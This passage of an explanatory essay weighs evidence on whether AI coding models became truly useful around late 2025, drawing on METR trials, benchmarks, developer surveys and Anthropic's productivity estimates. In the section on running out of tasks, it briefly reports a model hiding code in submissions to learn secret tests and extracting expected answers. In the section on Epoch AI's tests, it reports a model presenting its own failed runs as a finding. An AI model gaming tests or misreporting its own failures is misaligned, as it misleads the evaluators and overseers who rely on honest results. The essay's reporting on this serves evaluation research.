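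The second trial still offers some evidence of change among returning developers. By a rough calculation from the published intervals, which treats the two trials as independent, the ratio of their time with AI to their time without it was about 0.69 times the ratio METR had measured in the first trial, with a range from 0.50 to 0.95. That suggests a real improvement, but its cause is unclear. By then the models were newer, many developers had moved to agents such as Claude Code and Codex, and everyone had had more practice. The samples also differ, since the first trial's figure covers 16 people and the second's covers only the ten who came back.

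The estimated gain was smaller for the new developers than for the returning group. If large, familiar projects were part of the reason for the original slowdown, the new developers should have gained more, because their projects were smaller and younger. The intervals overlap so much that the difference may be chance, but it is still a reason to be careful with the claim that AI slows experts down on old code and speeds everyone else up.

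The trial also cannot show whether something special happened in November 2025, because it started more than three months before Opus 4.5 came out and METR's estimates do not separate the models.

### Old tasks and new ones

Even a perfect version of the second trial would have left out part of what programmers are enthusiastic about. Some participants said that agents had changed which tasks they took on, and a comparison of the same task with and without AI misses that. In a later note, METR (2026) separates the tasks that fill a typical day before AI is available from those that fill a typical day afterwards, and argues that

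speedup on old tasks ≤ gain in value ≤ speedup on new tasks

Suppose a programmer used to spend eight hours a day fixing bugs, and AI makes that work 1.25 times as fast, which is the speedup on old tasks. The programmer now spends four hours a day on bugs, doing what used to take five, and the other four building dashboards that would have taken 40 hours by hand. Nobody would have built the dashboards by hand, because they are worth only as much to the company as eight hours of bug fixing. The day's work would have taken 45 hours without AI, so the speedup on new tasks is 45/8, or about 5.6. But that work is worth only as much as 13 hours of bug fixing, so the programmer has become about 1.6 times as productive.

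All three numbers are correct, and people who argue about AI tend to quote whichever suits them. METR's first trial is closest to the left-hand side, because its tasks were ordinary work that the projects already wanted. Ashworth's lighting program and Ford's neglected side projects are on the right. A programmer can therefore report a fivefold speedup in good faith while a trial on the same person's old work finds a speedup of 25%. The number an employer should care about may be much closer to 25%.

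### One model against another

In November 2026 METR piloted a different design, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), in which participants all did the same task with a randomly assigned model. One group used Claude Opus 4.6 and the other used Claude Fable 5, released about four months after Opus 4.6. The task was to make a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing AI model further training, run as fast as possible. Each participant had eight hours of active working time. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 had achieved after eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

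The pilot is the first of these experiments to test the claim that programmers keep making. Someone who says "this one is finally good" is comparing a new model with an older one, while the earlier trials compared AI with no AI. In the pilot, the two groups worked on the same task under the same rules, and only the model was meant to differ. In principle, one could instead run a trial of AI against no AI for each generation and compare the results. But between METR's two trials of 2025, the people, the pay, the tools and the choice of tasks all changed along with the models, which makes the results hard to compare.

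The design also deals with several of the faults that ruined the follow-up. No participant has to work without AI, so enthusiasts have less reason to refuse. Participants don't choose the tasks, so they can't hold back the ones that suit AI best. The script's running time measures quality the same way for both groups, and the clock counts only active human work, so an agent running alone for an hour is less of a problem.

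The pilot's speedup of 1.8 measures how much sooner participants reached a given result, not how much better their result was after eight hours. People optimizing a program usually find the big improvements first, so a small advantage in quality can correspond to a large advantage in time. Suppose the participants with Opus 4.6 made the script 2.9 times as fast in the first 4.4 hours, and 3.0 times as fast by the end of the eight hours. Participants with Fable 5 who reached 3.0 after 4.4 hours would be only about 3% ahead at that point, but the speedup would still be 1.8.

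One would also expect a new model to do especially well at making a script faster, because the computer can time every attempt. The pilot covered a single task, and METR published it as a research note, which gets less review than its full reports. The pilot is good evidence that Fable 5 was a real improvement on Opus 4.6 for this kind of job, but it would be a mistake to apply the 1.8 to programming as a whole.

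More tasks would help, and they needn't be very expensive. *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes a fixed set of tasks for people to redo with the latest AI whenever an important model comes out. One might be writing a basic JavaScript interpreter, which it estimates would have taken a programmer without AI 80 hours in 2022. A round of 50 tasks, each taking an hour with AI, would cost around $10,000, or perhaps ten times that with experts in a valuable field. Two or three engineers should try each task, which would double or triple the cost. Because the 80 hours is only an estimate, the speedup over working by hand would be uncertain. But that uncertainty cancels out when comparing two models on the same task, provided the engineers are equally good and haven't done the task before.

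Neither design can show on its own that a model is the first *useful* one. Fable 5 beat Opus 4.6 in the pilot, but many programmers had been relying on Opus 4.5 and its successors for months. Suppose a job takes ten hours by hand. If people need nine hours with the old model and five with the new one, both models are useful and the new one is better. If they need 18 and ten, the old model adds eight hours and the new one saves no time. The speedup is 1.8 in both cases. Distinguishing them would require a third group that does the same job without AI, and METR would have to find people willing to join it.

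## Tests of the models: did ability jump when opinion did?

Benchmarks give every model the same tasks, so they can compare a model from 2024 with one from 2026 without relying on anyone's memory of the old one. They show very fast progress in programming through 2025 and 2026, but no clear jump in November 2025, when many programmers changed their minds. However, the best-known measurement of a model from that month is too imprecise to rule out a jump.

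### From single functions to whole programs

Coding benchmarks usually score an answer by running it. OpenAI published one called HumanEval in 2021 along with Codex, the model behind the original Copilot. HumanEval has 164 short Python problems. Each gives a model the start of a function and a description of what the function should do. The model writes the rest, and the answer counts only if the code passes every test. Codex solved 29% of the problems with one attempt at each. With 100 attempts at each, it produced at least one correct answer to about 70% of them, but a programmer would have had to work out which attempts were correct.

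GPT-4 reached 67% in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 92% in June 2024, so after three years HumanEval was barely useful for comparing the best models. A high score showed that a model could write a small, self-contained function from a clear description, which is roughly what Jaquith wanted from Copilot. People could easily mistake that for proof that the model could program. Some wrong answers also counted as correct, because each problem had only about eight tests, and researchers found these errors by adding more. The problems and their solutions had also spread across the web, so they could end up in later models' training data. This is called contamination, and it means that a model may be repeating an answer from its training data instead of working it out.

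SWE-bench, which researchers at Princeton released in 2023, tests models on bug reports and feature requests from 12 real Python projects. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the model gets a description of the problem and the project's code from before a human fixed it. The model then writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. The benchmark runs the tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it, along with older tests to check that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

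SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 tasks that people had checked for fairness, became the usual version of SWE-bench. A score of 60% does not mean that a model can fix 60% of the problems in real projects. The best models solved about half of the tasks in early 2025 and about three-quarters by August. According to *Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026), OpenAI announced on 23 February 2026 that the benchmark no longer measured progress among the best models, citing contamination and badly designed tests.

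Epoch AI had estimated that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed. But even a few flawed tasks matter more as models improve. If 8% of tasks are impossible and a model solves 80% of the total, those tasks account for two-fifths of its failures, and a better model can score at most 12 percentage points higher.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, which has longer and more realistic tasks. On its 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then checked the tasks, estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of them were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, so correct work could fail, while others were so lax that unfinished work passed. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only 70% are sound, so a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least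 a third of the broken ones, and those passes may be misleading.

MirrorCode, which Epoch AI and METR released in full in July 2026, tests whether an agent can write a whole program that behaves identically to an existing one. The agent can run the existing program and read its documentation, but it can't see the source code or use the internet. Epoch AI keeps about a third of the tests hidden, so the agent can't pass by copying the expected outputs into a table. A task counts as unsolved if even one output is wrong among hundreds or thousands of tests.

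In one task, Claude Opus 4.7 recreated gotree, a biology program with about 16,000 lines of code. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* estimates that this would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks without AI. Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251. The best AI versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, which strictly counts as a failure, but Epoch AI sensibly calls them near-perfect.

The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 led with 56% when MirrorCode was released. The leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%, according to Import AI (2026). Epoch AI has since dropped the smallest programs from its ranking and raised the budgets, so current scores can't be compared with these. MirrorCode is still not fully solved, although a METR researcher said in the discussion of *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* that models seemed to have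 partly saturated it while it was being built.

Contamination is possible here too, because most of the original programs are open source. Epoch AI looked for signs that models had memorised them. Models failed to recreate some programs they seemed to have memorised and recreated others that they showed no sign of having memorised, so memorisation probably doesn't explain most of the results. A high score shows that a model can finish a very long job when an existing program defines exactly what the code must do, as in the Ladybird port, but not that anyone could maintain the code afterwards.

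### Ability in hours

METR's time horizon turns benchmark results into a unit that means something outside the benchmark. METR first pays skilled people to do each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours.) For tasks without reliable times, it uses estimates. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, which is an S-shaped curve of the chance of success against the length of the task. One way to write it is

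*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵇ)

where *t* is the human time, *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is exactly one-half.

For GPT-5, *h* was 2 hours 17 minutes, and the model succeeded 80% of the time on 25-minute tasks (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Those two numbers make *b* about 0.81. The curve then predicts that GPT-5 would succeed on 86% of 15-minute tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks.

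A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The model's chance of success also isn't 50% on every two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. The same model could therefore succeed every time for one programmer and fail every time for another, even if their tasks take equally long.

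The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer or a recent hire. A developer who has worked on the code for five years might need far less time, so a long horizon is compatible with the slowdown in METR's first trial.

### Was November 2025 a break?

METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR researcher David Rein explains the figure in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). GPT-5, released 109 days earlier, had less than half the horizon of Opus 4.5, which looks like a jump.

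Horizons had already been growing quickly, however. In August 2025, three months before Opus 4.5 came out, Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated how long they took to double. Starting from GPT-5, his figures give these predictions for 24 November:

| Trend | Doubling time | Predicted horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run | 210 days | 3 hours 16 minutes |
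| 2024 | 185 days | 3 hours 26 minutes |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 4 hours |
| METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 | | 4 hours 49 minutes |

Opus 4.5 was about five weeks ahead of the 2025 trend and about four months ahead of the long-run one. All three predictions lie well inside the confidence interval. So the measurement fits a steady curve, provided it is the faster one already visible in August.

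Some people thought even this made too much of the result. One critic took the rate at which Claude Sonnet had improved between versions 4 and 4.5, assumed that Opus had improved equally fast since Opus 4, and calculated how far Opus 4.5 was ahead of that schedule on several measures:

- SWE-bench: on schedule
- Epoch AI's general index of ability: 1.3 months ahead
- average success on METR's tasks: 2.4 months ahead
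- METR's 50% horizon: 4.5 months ahead
- METR's 80% horizon: a month behind

The 50% horizon was 289 minutes, higher than the 200 to 226 minutes that would have agreed with the index and the average success rate.

The critic's assumption about Sonnet and Opus is fairly arbitrary, but the 80% horizon supports the general point. Programmers that winter mostly said that the models had become *reliable*, which was also the point of Willison's invisible line. METR's closest measure of reliability is the 80% horizon, which was 27 minutes for Opus 4.5, just two minutes longer than for GPT-5. But the 50% and 80% horizons come from the same fitted curve. A few extra successes on long tasks flatten it, which raises the 50% horizon and can lower the 80% horizon, so neither number should be taken literally.

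*How to game the METR plot* objects that just 14 tasks dominated the discussion of AI progress in 2025. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* points out that METR's intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months later and was obviously better. A measure that barely separates those two models can't show whether ability jumped in a particular month.

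Later results make it unlikely that the Opus 4.5 figure was a fluke. Opus 4.6 followed ten or eleven weeks later with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. If the true figure for Opus 4.5 was only 210 minutes, Opus 4.6 more than tripled it, and the critic's correction only moves the jump from November to February.

Epoch AI looked for a change of pace more systematically in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and checking how well each curve predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures: the general index, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics score. The best explanation was that reasoning models, which began to appear in 2024, had started higher than other models and improved two to three times as fast. Other accelerating curves also fitted well, so the exact shape of the acceleration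 is uncertain. Progress hadn't sped up on the fourth measure, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

So the pace of improvement probably did change, but about a year before the wave of converts. We would expect that delay if programmers switch when a model becomes useful enough for them, because conversions would follow, perhaps suddenly, only once ability had risen far enough.

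The time-horizon scale may distort how fast ability appears to have grown. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks, while difficulty rises fairly steadily outside that range. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. If this is right, the early growth in horizons was easier than it looked and is less impressive than the growth during 2025.

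ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons of individual models are much less certain. If the human times are all wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from each other, every horizon changes by a factor of 2.3.

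### Running out of tasks

By early 2026 models were becoming too good for METR's tasks to measure. METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that only 19 of the tasks would take a person more than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of those at least some of the time. With so few long tasks left unsolved, the model's limit is hard to estimate. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and in May 2026 it listed no time horizon for Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

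In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but couldn't put an upper limit on what the model could do. It judged the results consistent with progress roughly on trend. This result is relevant to the enthusiasm for Fable 5, a model of the same class that Anthropic launched on the same day.

Cheating is another problem. GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its trial submissions to learn about a task's secret tests, and on another task it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) found that the model's horizon depended heavily on how cheating attempts were treated. Finding a way around a test may be a sign of ability, but developers wouldn't want such a workaround in a patch.

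*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. An earlier analysis, *METR Time Horizons*, had found about 3.5 months for recent models, so the pace has hardly changed. A horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes in November 2025, doubling every 3.6 months, would reach about 48 hours a year later, close to a working week. But the human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates, so this agreement is weak evidence.

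The update also added tasks that depend on judgement, which a program can't easily score. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR rated the designs by newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas those from a year earlier were clearly below it. Because there are only a few such tasks, it is hard to say how fast models are improving at them.

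### When passing the tests isn't enough

METR also checked whether project maintainers would accept patches that pass SWE-bench's tests. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches by AI models, most of which had passed the tests, and 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers didn't know which patches came from AI models and which from humans.

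The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so some of their decisions depended on taste or chance. METR corrected for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. Even after that correction, acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic scores, and about half of the patches that passed the tests would not have got into the project. The repairs were also small, with the human versions changing about 17 lines on average.

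Some patches were rejected only for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. Others didn't fix the bug or broke other code. METR doesn't conclude that models are incapable of acceptable work, because they had just one attempt, while a human contributor would normally get comments and try again. The review was lenient in one respect, since METR told the maintainers not to mind if a patch lacked new tests.

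The gap matters for anyone who uses a benchmark score as the *p* in the break-even rule. A programmer with a threshold of 50% would expect to save time with a model that scores 60%. If maintainers would accept only 36% of its patches, the programmer would lose time, unless the rejected patches were quick to repair.

Models can also improve in ways that test scores don't measure. Between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September 2025, the main improvement in METR's study was in code quality. A programmer who found the models much better to work with that October could have been right even if the share of tasks that passed the tests had barely changed. Sonnet 4.5 is the newest model in the study, so the study offers no evidence about Opus 4.5.

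Epoch AI tested whether models could do its employees' work. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, it gave six models 11 tasks in October 2026 and graded their work as it would a colleague's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that those two newer models and four others also fell short of the standard for employees.

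Only some of this work is programming. The tasks include coding and data analysis, which the models handled better than the other tasks in October. Running a pilot experiment also involves code, but the worst mistake in that task was an error of judgement. GPT-6 Astra limited the length of the tested models' output so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles are mostly other kinds of work. The result is therefore weak evidence against a programmer's claim that Fable 5.2 writes good code.

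It also tests whether a model can replace an employee, which is a higher bar than usefulness. Work that meets 65% of the requirements can save time if the rest is easy to fix. Epoch AI also dropped one task (making a basic chart) from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first attempt and Epoch AI now partly automates it. If Epoch AI removes tasks once models can do them, models will keep failing the test as long as there is anything they can't do.

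Records from inside the AI companies show a similar gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used data from OpenAI and Google to estimate time horizons on their employees' real tasks. At an 80% success rate, the horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively, but they were extrapolated from Epoch AI's general index, so the exact ratios are unreliable. Employees may also give the models unusually hard problems, including some that nobody could solve. Still, OpenAI says that its models do worse on work from employees than on METR's original tasks.

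### A common scale

Jaquith in 2022 and Woolf in 2026 both said that a model changed how they work, but their accounts don't show how much better the second model was. Benchmarks can at least rank the models. Epoch AI's general index combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166. Scores therefore rose by 20 points in the 14 months before GPT-5 and by 16 in roughly the 14 months after it, with no sign of a sudden jump. On the software version of the index, however, Fable 5.1 scores 167 and Astra scores 164, which gives some support to programmers who prefer Fable.

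It is harder to say whether 16 points is a lot. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no scale of AI ability has equal steps, unlike the Celsius scale, where one degree is always the same difference in temperature. Without equal steps, "a big leap" and "a small increment" can both describe the same new model. A benchmark can still refute the claim that a new model is no better than the last one at a certain kind of task, or that nothing had improved for years before it.

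A benchmark can't refute a programmer's claim that the model is finally useful. A good one helps to estimate the *p* in the break-even rule, but not how long the work would have taken that programmer by hand, or how long they now spend on instructions and checking.

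## Surveys and records of use

Most announcements that a model is finally useful come from programmers who have just crossed their own threshold. A survey that repeats the same question every year also includes programmers who crossed theirs long ago or haven't yet, so it roughly shows how thresholds vary across the profession.

Stack Overflow has surveyed programmers about AI every year since 2023. The usage figures below come from its *A look back before we look forward* (2026), and the older opinion figures come from Tech.co's *Survey* and Tech Brew (2025).

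| Share of respondents who | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| use AI tools | 44% | 62% | 79% | new question |
| favour using them | 77% | 72% | 60% | 62% |
| trust their accuracy | | 43% | 33% | new answers |
| distrust their accuracy | | 31% | 46% | new answers |

Use rose by 18 percentage points in the first year and 17 in the second. Steady progress would produce about that pattern if thresholds were evenly spread. The figures provide no evidence that a single model won over most of the profession before mid-2025.

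Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) also measured how often people used AI. Of the 33,662 who answered, 47% used it daily, 18% weekly and 14% less often. Another 5% planned to start, and 16% had no plans to. A programmer who used AI every day and one who had no plans to use it could therefore each point to more than 5,000 respondents like them.

Use doesn't prove benefit, since some people use a tool only because their employer expects it. Survey totals also don't show how many people have stopped. If ten people start using AI and three stop, the total rises by seven.

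Stack Overflow changed its survey question about AI use in 2026, so the results are not directly comparable with those of earlier years. It had asked "Do you currently use AI tools in your development process?", but now asked about AI tools or agents "in your role at work" and gave a list of tools to tick. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) explains the change and warns that the respondents are not a random sample, since Stack Overflow finds them mainly through its own website, blog and email list. This may matter more now, because 64% visit the site less for simple questions, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), and the survey may increasingly miss the people who rely on AI most. The number of respondents fell from about 49,000 to 30,903.

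Even the question about attitudes changed slightly between 2025 and 2026, with the milder favourable answer going from "favorable" to "somewhat favorable". Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) shows the "very favorable" share rising from 23% to 32%, while the total favourable share hardly moved. The rise may reflect growing enthusiasm, but the new wording could also have led people with a plainly favourable view to choose "very favorable".

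Surveys of daily agent use offer the best comparison for judging the winter's converts. In 2025, 15% of professional developers told Stack Overflow that they used AI agents at work every day. When Stack Overflow (2026) repeated the question in a smaller kind of survey in April 2026, 40% of developers said they did. The two groups of respondents may differ, and some people may have started calling their tools "agents" between the surveys. Still, a rise of 25 points is too large to attribute to a few enthusiasts writing blog posts. Most developers in the April survey were not using agents daily, five months after Opus 4.5 came out.

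### More use, less trust

Between 2024 and 2025, use rose by 17 points and trust fell by 10. The two trends are compatible, because a programmer with a low threshold gains even from a model that fails half the time, as long as they catch the failures. In the 2025 survey, 66% of respondents complained about answers that were "almost right, but not quite". Yet 69% of those who used agents said the agents had made them more productive, but only 38% said the agents had improved the quality of their code.

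That explains why trust can be low, but not why it would fall while models were improving. One possible reason is that people give better models harder work. Suppose a programmer uses a model only for ten easy tasks a week, and it gets nine of them right. The next model gets 95% of easy tasks right and half of hard ones, where the old model got only a fifth of the hard ones, so the programmer starts giving it ten hard tasks a week as well. The new model is better at both kinds of task, but the share of its work that fails is 27.5%, up from 10% with the old model.

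Late adopters may also be more sceptical than early ones. Stack Overflow (2026) found in a March survey that 47% of weekly users named lack of trust as a barrier to learning with AI, compared with 38% of daily users. But late adoption can't fully explain the 2025 results, because at least 6,800 of the people who answered the trust question that year didn't use AI at all. They must have based their opinions on something other than regular use, such as old trials, colleagues' code or the news.

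Stack Overflow announced that more than 87% of respondents to its 2026 survey had some trust in AI's output, up from 31% the year before (its 2025 report gave 33%). The two years can't be compared, because the answer options changed. The most popular new answer, chosen by 48%, was "I trust it when I can easily verify the output", which many people who distrust AI could agree with. Only 23% said they trusted AI for many tasks, so the same table could be used to claim that trust had risen sharply or that it had collapsed.

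Two of Stack Overflow's 2025 headlines do not match the survey behind them. It reported that 52% of developers saw a positive effect on their productivity, but it had asked them only whether AI had changed how they worked. It also reported that only 29% of professionals still thought AI struggled with complex tasks. In its own table, 29% rated AI good or very good at them, and 41% rated it bad or very poor.

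DORA, a Google research group that studies how organisations deliver software, runs another annual survey. Google Cloud (2025) reports that 90% of DORA's 2025 respondents used AI at work, more than 80% believed it had made them more productive, and 30% had little or no trust in the code it wrote. Both DORA and Stack Overflow found many people using tools they didn't trust, but they surveyed different people and worded their questions differently, so the gap between DORA's 30% and Stack Overflow's 46% is hard to interpret.

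Perceived benefit doesn't always rise with use, either. In a repeated survey by the software company Atlassian, the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, as reported in InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Models improved enormously that year, so it is more likely that developers changed their point of comparison than that AI became much less useful. Someone who has worked with agents for a year may compare this month with last month rather than with writing everything by hand. A different mix of respondents could also explain the drop. Either way, the sum of such hours is a poor measure of productivity gains, especially since programmers in METR's first trial misjudged even whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

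In the State of AI survey of 7,258 web developers, the average estimate of how much code AI writes rose from 28% in 2025 to 56% in 2026, according to *The Hype Meets the Data* (2026).

### What the records count

Records of use don't depend on anyone's memory or mood. In February 2026, METR cited an estimate that Claude Code accounted for about 4% of public commits on GitHub. Later that year, Anthropic reported that the share of GitHub projects with coding agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025, and that Claude Code users spent an average of 20 hours a week with it. The two shares can't be compared, because a project counts as having agent activity whether an agent made one commit or a thousand. Both shares also leave out code copied from a chat window and most code that companies keep private.

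The growth in output is uneven. CircleCI sells a service that automatically builds and tests each change to a program. According to slides in *Don't Panic* (Meiss, 2026), average throughput across 28 million CircleCI runs rose by 59% in a year, but the median team's rose by only 4% and the bottom quarter's not at all. Almost all of the growth was in the top 5% of teams, so the average describes neither them nor the median team. An enthusiast on a top team and a sceptic on a median one could both be describing their workplace accurately.

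More changes also mean more to review. Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* reports on 22,000 developers whose work the company tracks. They completed 66% more epics (large planned pieces of work), but the median review time for changes rose 441%. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify reviewed its controls on quality and reliability after its merged changes per month more than doubled.

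DORA's results changed direction on speed but not on stability. TechTarget's *Google DORA* says AI tools no longer delayed the delivery of software in 2025, as they had the year before, but still made releases less stable. CircleCI has seen some recovery since then. In Confident Commit (2026), in *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, the company reports on more than 22 million runs from August 2026. The main versions of programs were passing their tests more often, after a five-year low, and developers were repairing failures sooner. Yet most teams weren't delivering any faster. They had simply started more work, and much of it was waiting for review. (CircleCI and Faros both sell products to companies with these problems.)

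Epics are closer to something a customer might notice than commits, merged changes or lines of code, which have the same weaknesses here as in the trials. In a count of changes, a fix to the payment system also counts the same as an adjustment to an unused dashboard. In JetBrains' *State of Developer Ecosystem Report* (2025), which covers 24,534 developers, 66% doubted or weren't sure that their company's metrics reflected their contributions.

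### Anthropic's three numbers

Between them, Anthropic and METR have published three kinds of estimate for Anthropic's staff and models. People often quote these estimates as if they measured the same thing.

| Quantity | Estimate | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Individual uplift: how much more a person gets done | 2x (November 2025), 4x (March 2026), both self-estimated | working without AI |
| Code volume: merged code per contributor | 8x (second quarter of 2026) | 2021 to 2024 |
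| Pace of model improvement | 1.9x (since October 2025) | March 2024 to October 2025 |

The first estimate of individual uplift comes from Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5, which describes the model's tests and risks. Heavy users on the staff reported a median uplift of 2x and a mean above 3x. In the March poll, 130 employees from research teams compared working with Claude Mythos Preview to working without AI. Anthropic asked them only about projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude the dashboards and neglected side projects that inflate such estimates. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the median answer of 4x plausible but says the true figure was probably somewhat lower.

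In May METR (2026) wrote that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people find such estimates hard to get right. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, 4x would make AI worth as much to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including in meetings and while thinking. The author considered that very unlikely. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor as the developers in METR's first trial, the true figure would be about 2.7x, though nobody knows whether that factor applies to them.

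The figure for merged code does not rely on self-estimates. Anthropic says that merged code per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024 and reached eight times that level in the second quarter of 2026, by which time Claude was writing more than 80% of the code. The company adds that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what 8x implies. (He was giving his own opinion, and others at METR disagree.) He starts with a standard economic model in which research output *Y* depends on the amount of code *C* and the amount of everything else *N*, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues:

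*Y* = *C*ˢ × *N*¹⁻ˢ

Here *s* is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If code increases by a factor *M* and everything else stays the same, output increases by

*U* = *M*ˢ

With *M* = 8 and *s* = 0.5, the uplift *U* is about 2.83.

This is more than the formula Bennett took from Brooks allows. If coding is half of the work and becomes instantaneous, people can do the same mix of work at most twice as fast. Kwa's researchers can change the mix by choosing projects that use more code and less of everything else. He argues that Anthropic's staff must be doing something like this, because they write eight times as much code as before, and they could use at most twice as much if each project needed code and other work in fixed proportions.

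The estimated uplift hardly depends on how easily code can replace other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers must be coding about 23 times as fast but for only 17% of their time, and the uplift is 2.75. If code is a fairly good substitute, they are coding about 4.8 times as fast for 83% of their time, and the uplift is 2.91. The differences in speed and time almost cancel when code volume has risen by a factor near *e*², or 7.4, and Anthropic's factor of 8 happens to be close. If AI speeds up important code less than unimportant code, the estimate drops to between 2.33 and 2.66.

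The other assumptions matter more. Kwa uses 0.5 for *s* because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. But 8 to the power of one-third is 2, so in the simple model the uplift exceeds 2x only if researchers used to spend more than a third of their time on coding. He also assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before. In METR's first trial, developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's 8x by Kwa's rough central figure of 1.83 gives 4.4x, which lowers the uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08.

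The weakest assumption is that researchers write only code worth the time it takes them. Kwa has seen colleagues at METR generate a lot of code they would never have written by hand, including a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on each other. Researchers may also write extra code with agents because it is fun. If much of the 8x is such code, it no longer shows that the researchers escaped the bottleneck. Kwa still thinks the uplift from coding agents is probably above 2x, with 2.5x as a reasonable central estimate. This excludes any help AI gives with other work, which would raise the total.

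Individual uplift speeds up progress by a smaller factor, because AI research also needs computing power. Kwa uses a formula suggested by Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress rises with labour to the power of 0.55 and with computing power to the power of 0.45. A labour uplift of 2.83 would speed up progress by a factor of 1.77 if computing power stayed the same. So a company could produce eight times as much code and nearly three times as much research per person while its pace of progress less than doubled.

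### How fast the models improve

METR later studied the pace of progress directly. Its staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen people and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's general index of ability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but wouldn't be surprised if the true ratio were 1.3 or 3.

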